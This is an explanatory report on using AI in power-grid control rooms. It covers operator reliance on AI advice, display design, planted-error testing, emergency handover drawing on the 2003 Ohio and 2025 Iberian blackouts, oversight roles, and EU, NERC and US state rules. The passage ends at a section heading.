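An AI can reduce the total number of mistakes even when people follow its bad advice. Suppose operators handle 90% of cases correctly on their own. With an AI whose advice is wrong in 1% of cases, they handle 96% correctly when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong. Over 10,000 cases, the AI prevents 594 mistakes and causes 40.

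The benefit disappears if each of those 40 mistakes does about 15 times as much harm as an ordinary one. That is unlikely for maintenance paperwork but quite possible for switching, where most mistakes cost some money and a few cut off a city. The reply is therefore a strong argument for AI support where the worst mistake is mild. Elsewhere, the company needs the gate and other independent checks to limit the damage.

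Good design can improve how well people and AI work together. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites 2019 research in which teams did better once people understood an AI's strengths and weaknesses, although the AI was no more accurate than before. An operator who knows that a tool is weak when two lines are out can check its output most closely on those days.

### Better displays and independent judgement

Showing operators how confident the AI is seems to help them catch its errors. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several additions to an AI adviser by measuring how often people followed its advice when it was right and when it was wrong. People relied less on wrong advice when they could see the AI's confidence. Showing the AI's past performance did not help. People still tended to follow wrong advice, perhaps because a good record made checking seem unnecessary. The company still has to test the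 confidence figures, as it would for an automatic threshold.

Written explanations are riskier. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. Teams given explanations were no more accurate than those shown only the AI's answer and confidence. Language models can write fluent explanations for almost anything, so an operator should be wary of a recommendation supported mainly by a well-written explanation.

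Showing operators what the automation is doing has worked better, though not for every kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found benefits when the automation controlled individual components, but not when it carried out the steps of a procedure. It is therefore reasonable to build a screen that shows the voltage assistant's set-point, limits and remaining reserve. There is less evidence that a similar screen would help operators follow an agent that plans and executes a long sequence of actions. When the AI recommends an action, the display should show facts the operator can check, such as the age of the data and which line would be closest to its limit.

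Another approach is to get the operator's judgement before showing the AI's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers to them did not show the same weakness when the AI was wrong. In a control room, the software could ask the operator which line is most at risk and whether any crew is working nearby, then show its proposal and point out any disagreement.

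This method takes time. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A company could limit the method to the ten most consequential recommendations in a shift, which would take 80 minutes at eight minutes each.

### Planted errors and manual practice

Planted errors are as useful in daily operation as in the advisory pilot. Without them, the company would need far too long to measure the catch rate of the operator in the illustration. To estimate a rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points, it needs about 80 errors. The improved AI takes 400 days to make that many, but the company can plant 80 in 40 days by planting two a day.

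Planted errors might also restore the operator's attention. Two a day would bring the share of wrong recommendations back to about 1%. If the operator then caught 70% of errors again, about 22 real errors would go uncaught each year instead of 51.

That is an assumption, and Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Some precautions should reduce this problem. Operators should know that the company plants errors, and the software should reveal each one as soon as the operator has made a decision. It must also block planted errors from reaching equipment and stop planting them when the grid is under stress. The measured catch rate will probably still overstate the share of real errors that operators would catch, since staff can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

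Catching an error is of little use if the operator no longer knows what to do instead. Bainbridge's first suggestion is that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. On a power grid, the software could hide its recommendations for an hour while operators work out their own remedies, then show both sets. This would give operators practice and give the company an up-to-date comparison between them and the AI.

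Such an hour has to fall in a quiet period, so operators need a simulator to prepare for a storm. According to Bainbridge, they can learn a plant's basic behaviour on a very simple simulator, but need a realistic one to develop fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can include faults that nobody has foreseen, so instructors should teach general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. Bainbridge also expected operators of the most reliable automation to need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. This training could reduce what a company saves on staff by using the AI.

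Picault and Goubet note that experienced operators have little time to teach newcomers, and suggest that an AI assistant could help trainees explore the grid with simulation tools. The assistant would have to let trainees attempt a problem before it offers a solution, or they will practise asking for answers.

### Fewer recommendations, and ones operators can change

The simplest way to give each recommendation more thought is to send operators fewer of them. Suppose 140 of the 200 are minor and the gate can keep them within harmless limits. The other 60 could then get five minutes each, which takes 300 minutes instead of 400 and leaves time for a simulation or a call to field staff. The workload also has to be manageable each hour, not just on average over the day. If 30 of the 60 arrive in one hour, checking them takes 150 minutes, so the software should rank them and warn the supervisor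 that one person can't keep up.

Operators learn from making easy decisions, and Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. It would be better to start by automating work that teaches operators nothing about the grid. *Perspectives on Future Power System Control Centers for Energy Transition* (Marot, Kelly and colleagues, 2022) recommends automating tedious, repetitive tasks that don't improve awareness, and singles out logging and reporting. Operators can then spend the time saved on checking recommendations, without losing practice at running the grid.

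Operators may also understand a recommendation better if they can change it. Koster and colleagues designed a two-way version of GridOptions that would allow this. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that support can help with learning and motivation if it reflects an operator's own way of deciding. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

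In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people and software performed significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone. Before paying for a two-way tool, a company should therefore give the same cases to operators alone, to the AI with its gate, and to operators using the tool. Some cases should include AI errors that a power-flow calculation won't reveal, since those are the errors people are most needed to catch.

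## Deciding who acts in an emergency

The third part of the rule puts people in charge during emergencies, but the first response to an emergency on a power grid has been automatic for decades. By the time an operator reads the first alarm, relays have opened breakers, and other devices may have started to disconnect customers. No grid could follow the rule if being in charge meant approving every emergency action.

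The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how widely the speeds differ. A panel of 49 experts from European grid companies and regulators investigated it for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission companies. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) presents the findings, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers them in more detail. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds material on the control room. The typical times below are rounded engineering values.

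| Response | What acts | Typical time | On 28 April 2025 | Source for that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | Fixed thresholds in each device | A fraction of a second | 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnected in about a second | Power Magazine |
| Automatic load shedding, which disconnects some customers to save the rest | Fixed frequency thresholds | Under a second to a few seconds | Started as designed but could not stop the collapse | ENTSO-E |
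| Automatic generation control, which orders plants up or down to hold the frequency | Control room software with a fixed formula | New orders every few seconds, which plants take minutes to follow | Too slow to matter | Inferred from the timing |
| Switching and redispatch (changing what plants produce) | Operators | Minutes to hours | 22 pieces of equipment switched in ten minutes, an unusually fast pace | EPRI |
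| Restoration after a blackout | Operators and field crews | Hours to days | Just under 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain | Power Magazine |

### Decisions that engineers make in advance

People still decide what a relay does, but they do so years before an emergency, and a technician can test the device just above and just below its threshold. For load shedding, staff likewise choose beforehand which districts lose power first and at what grid frequency.

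A learned controller has no such threshold to check, so the company has to rely on test results. These are weakest for emergencies, because emergencies are rare and the next one may be unlike any before it. The 2025 blackout was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage, so a controller trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of that kind.

Fixed rules can also fail. Load shedding in Spain and Portugal was designed mainly for a shortage of generation, when the frequency falls. The danger that day was high voltage, and EPRI points out that disconnecting customers can sometimes push the voltage higher. The panel also found that some power plants disconnected too early because their protection had a lower voltage threshold than the rules required, or no time delay. A fixed rule is therefore trustworthy only in the emergencies its designers considered, and only if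 someone has checked the settings in the field. Investigators could at least find the wrong thresholds afterwards, which would have been much harder with a learned controller.

The rule of keeping automation to low-stakes tasks needs more precise wording. Fixed, verified automation should handle events that unfold too fast for anyone to think, and people should decide in advance what it does. People should make the decisions themselves whenever there is time to think, and AI may advise them. An AI should act in the fastest events only where conventional equipment makes a wrong action harmless.

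AI can still help design fast emergency responses in advance. Engineers could use a learned agent to search simulations for unusual ways a grid could collapse, then write and test a fixed rule for each one. If the agent misses one, the grid is no worse protected than before.

### Ohio in 2003: enough time but no alarms

The two blackouts below show when a person could have acted and what an AI adviser might have added, though AI caused neither.

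On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight northeastern states and into Canada. According to BTW Media, a technology news site that follows the official chronology, the alarm and logging software at the utility FirstEnergy failed at about 14:14. The grid was still within its limits shortly before 15:05. The first high-voltage line failed at 15:05:41, after touching a tree, and other lines followed. FirstEnergy's staff had about an hour from the first line failure, and nearly two hours from the loss of the alarms, to act before the failures became uncontrollable.

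The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the August 2003 blackout could have been prevented. The earliest opportunity was to keep trees away from the lines. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) holds the organizations responsible for clearing the trees accountable and says that blaming the tree is useless. The last opportunity was to disconnect part of FirstEnergy's system around Cleveland, a drastic step that investigators said could have stopped the blackout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. FirstEnergy's staff didn't do this because they did not understand how bad the situation had become.

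An AI adviser could plausibly have helped here, because the operators lacked information and had time to check a warning. Software that read the substations' measurements directly could have detected that line currents were changing while the list of alarms stayed empty. An operator who doubted the warning could have phoned a substation. But a much simpler program would have caught the same fault by sending a test alarm every minute and sounding a siren if the alarm didn't appear on the screen.

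The AI's usefulness would have depended on the source of its data. An assistant that summarized the alarm system's output would have had nothing to summarize after 14:14. It might have reported that there were no significant alarms, which is worse than giving no report.

A warning sign also appeared before the alarms failed. The Task Force's chapter on *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* describes an operator who was worried about low voltage by 13:13 and asked for more reactive power to support it. Dispatchers said the voltages were low but consistent with past values. A model that learned what was normal from those values could have made the same mistake. A calculation of the remaining reactive power reserve would not depend on what staff were used to.

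### Spain and Portugal in 2025: no time at the end

In the voltage assistant's example, the plant risked running out of reactive power to supply. In Spain, by contrast, the voltage rose because too little equipment was absorbing reactive power.

Wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. Suppose a group of plants absorbs 20 megavars for every 100 megawatts it produces. If its output falls by 500 megawatts, it absorbs 100 megavars less and the voltage rises. If the voltage rises high enough, protective devices disconnect other plants, which stop absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises further. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but some plants were required to stay connected only up to that same voltage, so there was little or no margin.

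Power oscillated across the grid twice in the half hour before the collapse, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines. This calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push it up. From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed quickly. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, taking 355 megawatts of generation offline. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more in several provinces within the next two seconds. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer near Granada.

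Operators had shunt reactors, large coils that could have lowered the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand, and there wasn't enough time. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip.

The decisions that could have helped came earlier. The table, written with hindsight, draws mostly on EPRI, which raises several of these actions as questions.

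| When | What people could have done | What an AI adviser might have added |
|---|---|---|
| The night before | Replace a plant in the southwest that had dropped out of the voltage-control plan | A simulation of the next day without that plant, which conventional software can also run |
| From 10:30 | Treat the morning's large voltage swings as a warning and run the grid with wider margins | A comparison with similar days |
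| 11:06–12:32 | Start hydroelectric plants that can regulate voltage | A list of available plants with the simulated effect of each |
| 12:22–12:32 | Reconnect reactors once the oscillations had stopped | A warning that the remaining capacity would take too long to connect later |
| After 12:32 | Nothing by hand | Nothing |

Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review and supplied data for it. EPRI also used public reports published before the final one. Both companies own power plants in Spain, and the panel criticized the voltage support from some conventional plants, so plant owners have an interest in emphasizing the control room's mistakes. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, insists it "did not fail". There is less room to dispute the central finding from the panel's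 simulations, that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the collapse.

#### Why better advice might not have been enough

An adviser would probably have been less useful than the table suggests, because operators already knew about the main problem. In recordings EPRI reviewed, operators discussed the shortage of plants in the south that could control voltage. Red Eléctrica's own report, cited by EPRI, says the emergency measures were taken in order of cost rather than effectiveness. An AI that ranked its suggestions by cost would have produced much the same order.

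The adviser would also have needed an accurate model of the grid. Neither the transmission company nor the local ones could see most rooftop solar panels, and protection settings at many plants differed from the requirements. In Brazil in 2023, operators did not know they were running the grid at risk because their software used inaccurate models of inverter-based plants. When one line failed, about 30 million people lost power. An AI using the same models would also have indicated that the grid was safe.

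Software could most plausibly have helped in Spain by calculating faster. Contingency analysis typically runs every five to fifteen minutes. Operators made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, and in one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines. The grid could therefore have changed since the last analysis. A tool that simulated each action before the operator took it might have shown that calming the oscillations would raise the voltage. It wouldn't have to be AI, since TenneT's new platform already cuts conventional security calculations from minutes to seconds.

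The panel's answer for the final minute is also conventional. Power Magazine reports a recommendation that grid companies control shunt reactors automatically, while Enlit describes a more cautious recommendation to analyse the options and consider a common European approach. Either way, a reactor that connects whenever the voltage stays above a threshold for a few seconds needs no machine learning, and engineers can test it in advance.

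### Data centres that disconnect within seconds

Large computing sites are making very fast events more common. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued the final version of its alert about these sites to grid companies. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden drops and oscillations in the sites' demand, which take seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), mentions several incidents in 2024 and 2025 in which more than a gigawatt of data-centre demand reportedly disconnected at once.

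Losing demand raises the grid's frequency, the opposite of losing a power plant. On the 30,000-megawatt grid used earlier to illustrate dynamic simulation, a sudden loss of 1,000 megawatts of demand would raise the frequency by about 0.2 hertz a second until automatic controls responded. An assistant that makes a decision every five minutes might miss the event, and an operator would see it only afterwards.

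NERC's 2026 alert, *Essential Action to Industry*, asks for seven actions, mostly for preparation. Engineers should work out which faults could make many computing sites disconnect together and tell the companies that balance the grid how much demand would be lost. Recording devices should capture what each site does in a disturbance. Under the last action, grid operators would set up direct contact with the sites and give them instructions that prevent emergencies.

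An operator can't phone a site in time to stop it from disconnecting in two seconds, but an hour before a storm, the operator could ask the site to reduce its demand gradually or postpone a large job. The operator also has time then to decide how large a sudden loss the grid should be able to withstand that evening. AI could help, for instance by forecasting which sites will be running at full power. If the forecast is wrong, the operator will have prepared for the wrong amount, so the reserve should not depend on the forecast alone.

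### When conditions leave the tested range

Many emergencies develop more slowly, and an AI with active control may be running when they begin. The company, not the AI, has to decide beforehand what the AI will do once conditions go beyond those it was tested in. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that in new conditions, an AI may fail to act, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The gate outside the model should therefore detect the change and impose one of four responses.

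| Response | Suitable when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nothing urgent depends on the next output, as with a tool that reviews maintenance requests | People who relied on the output suddenly have more work |
| Hold the last safe setting | A conventional controller keeps working around that setting | The setting may no longer suit the grid |
| Turn advisory | A person has time to check each suggestion | The suggestions are as untested as the actions would have been |
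| Continue within tighter bounds | Stopping would be more dangerous and nothing else can do the work | The bounds may be wrong for this emergency |

The voltage assistant's fallback holds the last setting, which has to be the target voltage so that the plant's regulator still absorbs more reactive power when the voltage rises. If the fallback froze the amount of reactive power instead, the plant would stop responding to the voltage, much like the Spanish wind and solar plants.

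Tighter bounds are hard to choose because the safe direction depends on the emergency. The company could allow the assistant to lower the target voltage in an emergency but not to raise it. This would have been sensible in Spain, where the voltage was too high, and harmful in Ohio, where it was too low. Unless the gate can reliably distinguish the two situations, it's safer to hold the setting and call an operator. Tighter bounds are better suited to software that balances the grid, like Swissgrid's autopilot, because a sudden stop would interrupt balancing orders until operators began to give them by hand. The software could continue with smaller orders while they take over.

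An assistant that switches to an advisory role in an emergency should also change what it displays. Its usual ranking of options has no track record in these conditions, so the operator needs to see the measurements, how old they are, and the simulated effect of any action under consideration.

### Preparing the person who takes over

All four responses eventually give more work to a person, who may have spent hours watching software work and be somewhat out of practice. If the handover comes too late, the operator is responsible for a failure that nobody can prevent.

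Suppose an operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, four to understand the situation, five to simulate a remedy and two to carry it out. The AI then has to hand over control at least 12 minutes before the damage would occur. If it does so only ten minutes before an overloaded line fails, a person will formally be in charge but won't have enough time to prevent the failure.

#### Early warning and a status summary

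The warning should therefore come before the AI reaches the edge of its tested range. The voltage assistant's tests covered solar output up to 40% of demand. If that share rises by one percentage point every three minutes on a clear morning, an alarm at 36% gives the operator 12 minutes. The gate should keep the grid at a safe setting until the operator confirms the takeover, and alert a second person if the operator doesn't answer. The handover also needs testing. Sharma and Pursiainen cite ISO's 2024 specification TS 8200, which covers the transfer of control from an AI to a person.

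The panel wants grid companies to develop indicators that show when a grid has become weak and its voltage could change quickly. According to Enlit, these are meant to give operators some sense of urgency before the next incident.

Operators taking over also need a short summary on one screen. It should list the changes made in the last hour and who or what made them, the present settings, any doubtful readings, and the limit the grid is closest to breaking. It should also show how long each reserve takes to use. In Spain at 12:32, "42% of reactor capacity available" would have sounded reassuring without the warning that this capacity could only be switched manually. A fixed program should fill in the screen from logs and measurements, rather than a language model, because an operator in a hurry is unlikely to notice an invented line in a fluent paragraph.

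#### Drills and restarting the grid by hand

Drills should include the failure of the AI itself, preferably while operators are handling another problem. EPRI observes that Europe, unlike North America, has no common standard for training or certifying grid operators. Some European companies train operators only on the job, and others have simulators that cannot reproduce the fast behaviour of a modern grid. EPRI suggests running the grid with larger margins until training and tools improve. Better simulators could teach operators to recognize the conditions that develop in the hours before a collapse, although even a perfect one could not prepare them to stop a collapse that takes 27 seconds.

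After a total blackout, operators first start plants that need no outside power to start, a step called a black start. They use these plants to supply small areas and then join the areas together. Spain also received power from France and Morocco. Operators tried and failed to restart several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, from within, and had to reconnect them from neighbouring regions. Failed telephone links, trouble starting plants and uncontrollable solar output slowed the work.

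Operators have time to think while restoring power, so an AI could reasonably help by proposing which line or plant to reconnect next. But a blackout can cut off its data and communications. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of voice links and telemetry that don't rely on public networks. Staff also need to be able to restart the grid with a telephone and written procedures.

The panel wants realistic black-start tests and joint restoration exercises at least every three years. That may be far too rare for individual operators. If a control room has six shift teams and one takes part each time, each team gets a turn every 18 years. The company should run shorter exercises in between, so that every operator has rebuilt a simulated grid without the AI before having to rebuild a real one.

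### Whether operators need AI most in a crisis

Supporters of AI argue that the rule withholds help when operators need it most. ERCOT expects machine-learning tools to help its operators make faster, better-informed decisions in critical moments. The case for help is strong. If 600 alarms arrive in ten minutes and each takes three seconds to read, reading them all takes half an hour. Even Sharma and Pursiainen, who want people in command during crises, say that stress and too much information worsen human judgement. Without an AI's advice, a tired operator may have to rely on an old calculation.

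Switching off every AI tool would create another handover to an unprepared person, because operators who use an assistant every day would lose it in the middle of an emergency and have to change how they work.

But a crisis is also when AI is least reliable, and its alerts can overload the operator. Both sides have a point, because "AI help" covers very different things. The decision should depend on whether an operator can notice a wrong output in time, and on what happens if nobody does.

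| Kind of help | Does it fit the rule? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping related alarms | Yes | The full list stays visible, and a separate check confirms that alarms are arriving |
| Finding procedures and drafting log entries | Yes | The operator sees the original procedure and reads each entry |
| Pointing out stale or contradictory readings | Yes | The tool does not depend on the system it is checking |
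| Setting up a simulation of the operator's own idea | Yes | A conventional solver does the calculation, and the screen shows which case it ran |
| Recommending a switching action | Sometimes | There is time to simulate it and to check with field staff |
| Switching lines or disconnecting customers by itself | No | Fixed automation acts within seconds, and people decide the rest |

The first four save time without making the decision. They would have been useful in both blackouts, although a grouping tool needs the separate check to avoid FirstEnergy's problem. A recommendation is harder to classify because the time available can shrink during the event. The screen could count down to the last moment the operator can still check the suggestion. After that, the tool should withdraw it, because the operator would be approving something they had no time to check.

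The company also has to give operators the authority to act on good advice. NLR lists "deference to expertise" among the principles of highly reliable organizations, and in a control room the expert is often the person on shift. Yet EPRI finds that operators in recent blackouts around the world did not feel empowered to change the market's generation plan. Written procedures should say that the operator on shift may start expensive plants, cancel exports or disconnect part of a city without first asking a manager. An adviser in Ohio might have recommended cutting off part of the Cleveland area with half an hour to spare, but this would not have helped if the operator had to spend that half hour looking for someone to approve it.

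## Assigning responsibility and meeting legal duties

A company has to put the oversight of an AI system in writing, as it does with an operator's emergency powers. Before anyone switches the system on, the company should record who oversees it, what skills they need, when they may stop it and who is responsible for the result.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) provide a template for assigning responsibility in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an operator who merely sits near the screen doesn't count as an overseer. The company has to appoint people, train them and give them time for the work. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, a much harder test than checking that someone has been named as overseer.

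### Who oversees what

The template first describes the task, the AI's known weaknesses, the people who use it and the organization around them. It then covers oversight, which usually needs several groups of people. Real-time overseers can correct or stop a single output before it does harm. Systemic overseers study results over weeks or months and can retrain or redesign the AI. Compliance overseers check whether everyone else follows the law and the company's rules.

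In the air traffic example, AI predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, warns of possible collisions and recommends new flight paths. Its listed weaknesses include recommendations that can solve one conflict but create another. Controllers oversee the AI in real time as part of their ordinary work. They can accept a recommendation, change it, reject it, check with a pilot or supervisor, or turn the function off and return to manual procedures. Engineers investigate failed predictions using logs that include intermediate steps, such as the wind estimate behind a predicted path. Compliance officers work separately from operations and can demand evidence or suspend a system.

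The example also contains the kind of gap the template should expose. One entry authorizes both controllers and supervisors to disable a malfunctioning system, but a later one leaves switching systems on and off to supervisors. A controller with a faulty collision warning shouldn't have to work out which entry applies.

Gaube and colleagues filled in the template themselves for four uses: air traffic, hiring, insulin pumps and medical scans. In the hiring case, they noticed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. So the template can reveal gaps in an oversight plan, but nobody has yet measured whether companies that use it have fewer accidents.

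### An illustration: overseers for the voltage assistant

The entries below apply the template to the hypothetical voltage assistant, whose known weaknesses include faulty instruments and small steps that add up.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The operator on shift, with the shift supervisor as backup | A named control engineer and a data specialist | An officer outside operations |
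| Skills | Certification, recent practice in controlling voltage by hand, and knowledge of the assistant's weaknesses | Grid modelling and error statistics | Auditing and reliability rules |
| What they watch | Set-point, remaining reserve, age of the data | Rejected requests, approval times, planted errors that operators missed | Access rights, expired permissions, gaps in the records |
| How often | Throughout the shift | Weekly, and after every update | Every six months, and after an incident |
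| Authority | Switch the assistant off at any hour without asking | Narrow its limits or order new tests | Suspend it until the evidence is complete |
| What they answer for | Responding to a clear alarm that leaves enough time | The limits, the tests and the timing of alarms | Reporting what the others failed to do |

Either the operator or the supervisor can turn the assistant off, but both must agree to turn it back on. This rule avoids the confusion in the air traffic example. An executive is responsible for the decision to use the assistant and for providing enough staff to oversee it.

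Leyli-abadi and colleagues include a regulatory officer who checks the final decision against set standards. Because a voltage change is possible every five minutes, the officer could only review a sample of decisions afterwards.

### When European law treats AI as a safety component

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. An AI system now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or performance optimization doesn't qualify, unless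 its failure would endanger health and safety.

That exception matters because the provider, the company that develops or sells the AI, determines its intended purpose. A provider could describe the voltage assistant as a tool for optimizing performance, but that description wouldn't keep it out of the high-risk class if a malfunction could cause a dangerous blackout.

It is less clear how direct the danger has to be. An explanatory passage in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect equipment or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The voltage assistant might not fit that description. But a blackout can kill people who depend on electrical medical equipment, so a court could decide that the new wording covers most tools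 that affect supply. An app that tells a field crew which line is dead is an easier case, since a wrong answer could directly kill a worker.

The Act also exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as preparing for an assessment that a person will make. The supplier of an AI assistant that reviews maintenance requests would probably claim this exemption and would have to document its reasons.

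A company can't use the legal test in place of its own definition of a critical task. Under the legal test, it doesn't matter whether anyone could correct an error in time, and a loss of supply matters only if it endangers people or property. A tool that could black out an empty industrial estate might therefore be critical to the company but not high-risk in law.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

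Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, although awareness doesn't guarantee that they will catch an error.

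Article 26 requires the company that uses the AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support. The July amendments left both articles unchanged. As Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. A company can let a high-risk system act without case-by-case approval, as long as people can oversee it and intervene.

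If a power company turns a general chatbot into a high-risk switching adviser, the company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties in place of the original supplier. The supplier normally still has to provide documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be changed into a high-risk system. A company should therefore read the supplier's terms before building on the product.

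These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety law, such as AI in lifts. National Law Review warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

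Many systems may stay outside the rules even after those dates. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling more units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A tool installed in November 2027 could therefore run for years without being designed to meet Article 14. Replacing its language model would probably count as a significant change, and revising a procedure that it retrieves probably wouldn't, but the amendments don't settle either case. The Act sets a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities.

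Companies used to have to ensure that staff who use any AI, high-risk or not, had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July they have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. An hour's online course might satisfy this duty, but it wouldn't make an operator competent under Article 26.

### What NERC's standards already require

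NERC's reliability standards, which also apply in much of Canada, bind grid companies whatever tools their operators use.

| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves unsaid about AI |
|---|---|---|
| PER-003, certification | Certified people in real-time operating positions | How much of their work software may do |
| PER-005, training | A structured training programme, with emergency simulations at companies that control certain critical limits | Whether operators must practise without AI or with a faulty one |
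| TOP-001, operations | Action to keep the grid reliable, and an assessment of its state at least every 30 minutes | Whether a learned model may produce the assessment |
| TOP-010, monitoring | A separate monitor that tells operators when the alarm software fails | Whether an AI filter on top of the alarms needs one too |
| CIP-010, security | Control over changes to important computer systems, with prior testing at the largest control centres | Whether the AI's decisions are any good |

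NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so an AI cannot be certified as one or fill the position. But a certified operator who approves 200 recommendations in a shift without reading them still satisfies the certification rule.

TOP-001 makes the company, rather than the individual operator, responsible for keeping the grid reliable. The company can act itself or instruct others, who must comply unless doing so would be physically impossible, unsafe, harmful to equipment or illegal. The standard doesn't explicitly authorize the operator on shift to disconnect customers without calling a manager, so the company's own procedures have to.

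TOP-001 requires companies to let individual operators approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and assessment tools. If an AI tool falls in that category, an operator should be able to refuse a planned update on the afternoon before a storm.

The alarm monitor required by TOP-010 addresses the failure that left FirstEnergy's staff unaware of the danger in 2003. A similar rule for AI would require an independent signal when an assistant stops receiving fresh data, but no NERC standard yet contains such a rule.

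### New York's reports and Britain's guidance

In September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered utilities to describe their uses of AI. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), they must report twice a year and say whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI. The first reports were due in mid-November. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, said it would provide an inventory of its AI uses.

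The commission is worried about privacy and about AI that makes things up. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described AI in critical infrastructure as a new kind of threat that hardly existed a few years ago. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the current uses. The commission's chair, Rory Christian, said some of this work had already benefited New Yorkers. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls the inquiry an audit, but the growing dependency was a concern when the inquiry began, before any utility had filed a report, so it isn't yet an audit finding.

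A utility can start using a tool without first getting permission and report it months later. The commission also can't tell from the word "generative" whether a person approves the tool's output. The order probably doesn't apply to NYISO, the separate, federally regulated company that runs the state's high-voltage grid.

In March 2026, the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026) made a softer request, asking electricity, gas and larger water companies to take part in an inquiry into their use of AI.

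Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published its guidance *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in May 2025. It covers governance, risk and staff competence, and Ofgem expects companies to take more care where the risks are greater. The guidance created no new legal duties, so a company breaks no rule merely by ignoring it, but existing licence conditions and safety law still apply when companies use AI.

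### How much of the three-part rule is law

| Part of the rule | Binding law | Voluntary advice | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts alone only on low-stakes tasks | No general ban; extra EU duties for safety components from December 2027 | CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control | Which tasks qualify |
| Simulation comes first | EU providers must test high-risk AI before release, from December 2027; NERC requires some security tests | CISA and its partners recommend test systems before live use | Scenarios, number of runs and most pass marks |
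| People are in charge in emergencies | NERC requires certified operators; the EU will require a way to stop high-risk AI | NERC's white paper gives the operator the final input; ISO specifications cover the transfer of control | Who may act without permission, and when the AI hands over |

Today, substantial law exists only for the third part, and most of it predates the AI. Even for that part, the NERC standards ensure that a qualified person is present, but not that the person has enough time to decide.

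European testing rules will come closer to requiring simulation first. Providers will have to test against measures and thresholds they set beforehand, but the law doesn't require them to use a simulator. It even allows them to test high-risk AI in real-world conditions before release, if the plan is approved and people can reverse the AI's outputs. NERC requires some companies to train their operators on simulators, but it has no equivalent requirement for AI that advises those operators.

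Keeping automation to low-stakes tasks is almost entirely a matter of company policy. Policy has some advantages over a fixed legal list of such tasks, which would soon be out of date and would ignore differences between grids. But a new manager can relax the policy without asking anyone. A company can make that harder by writing the limits into its contracts and safety procedures, where changes need a second signature.

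### Overseers who take the blame without having control

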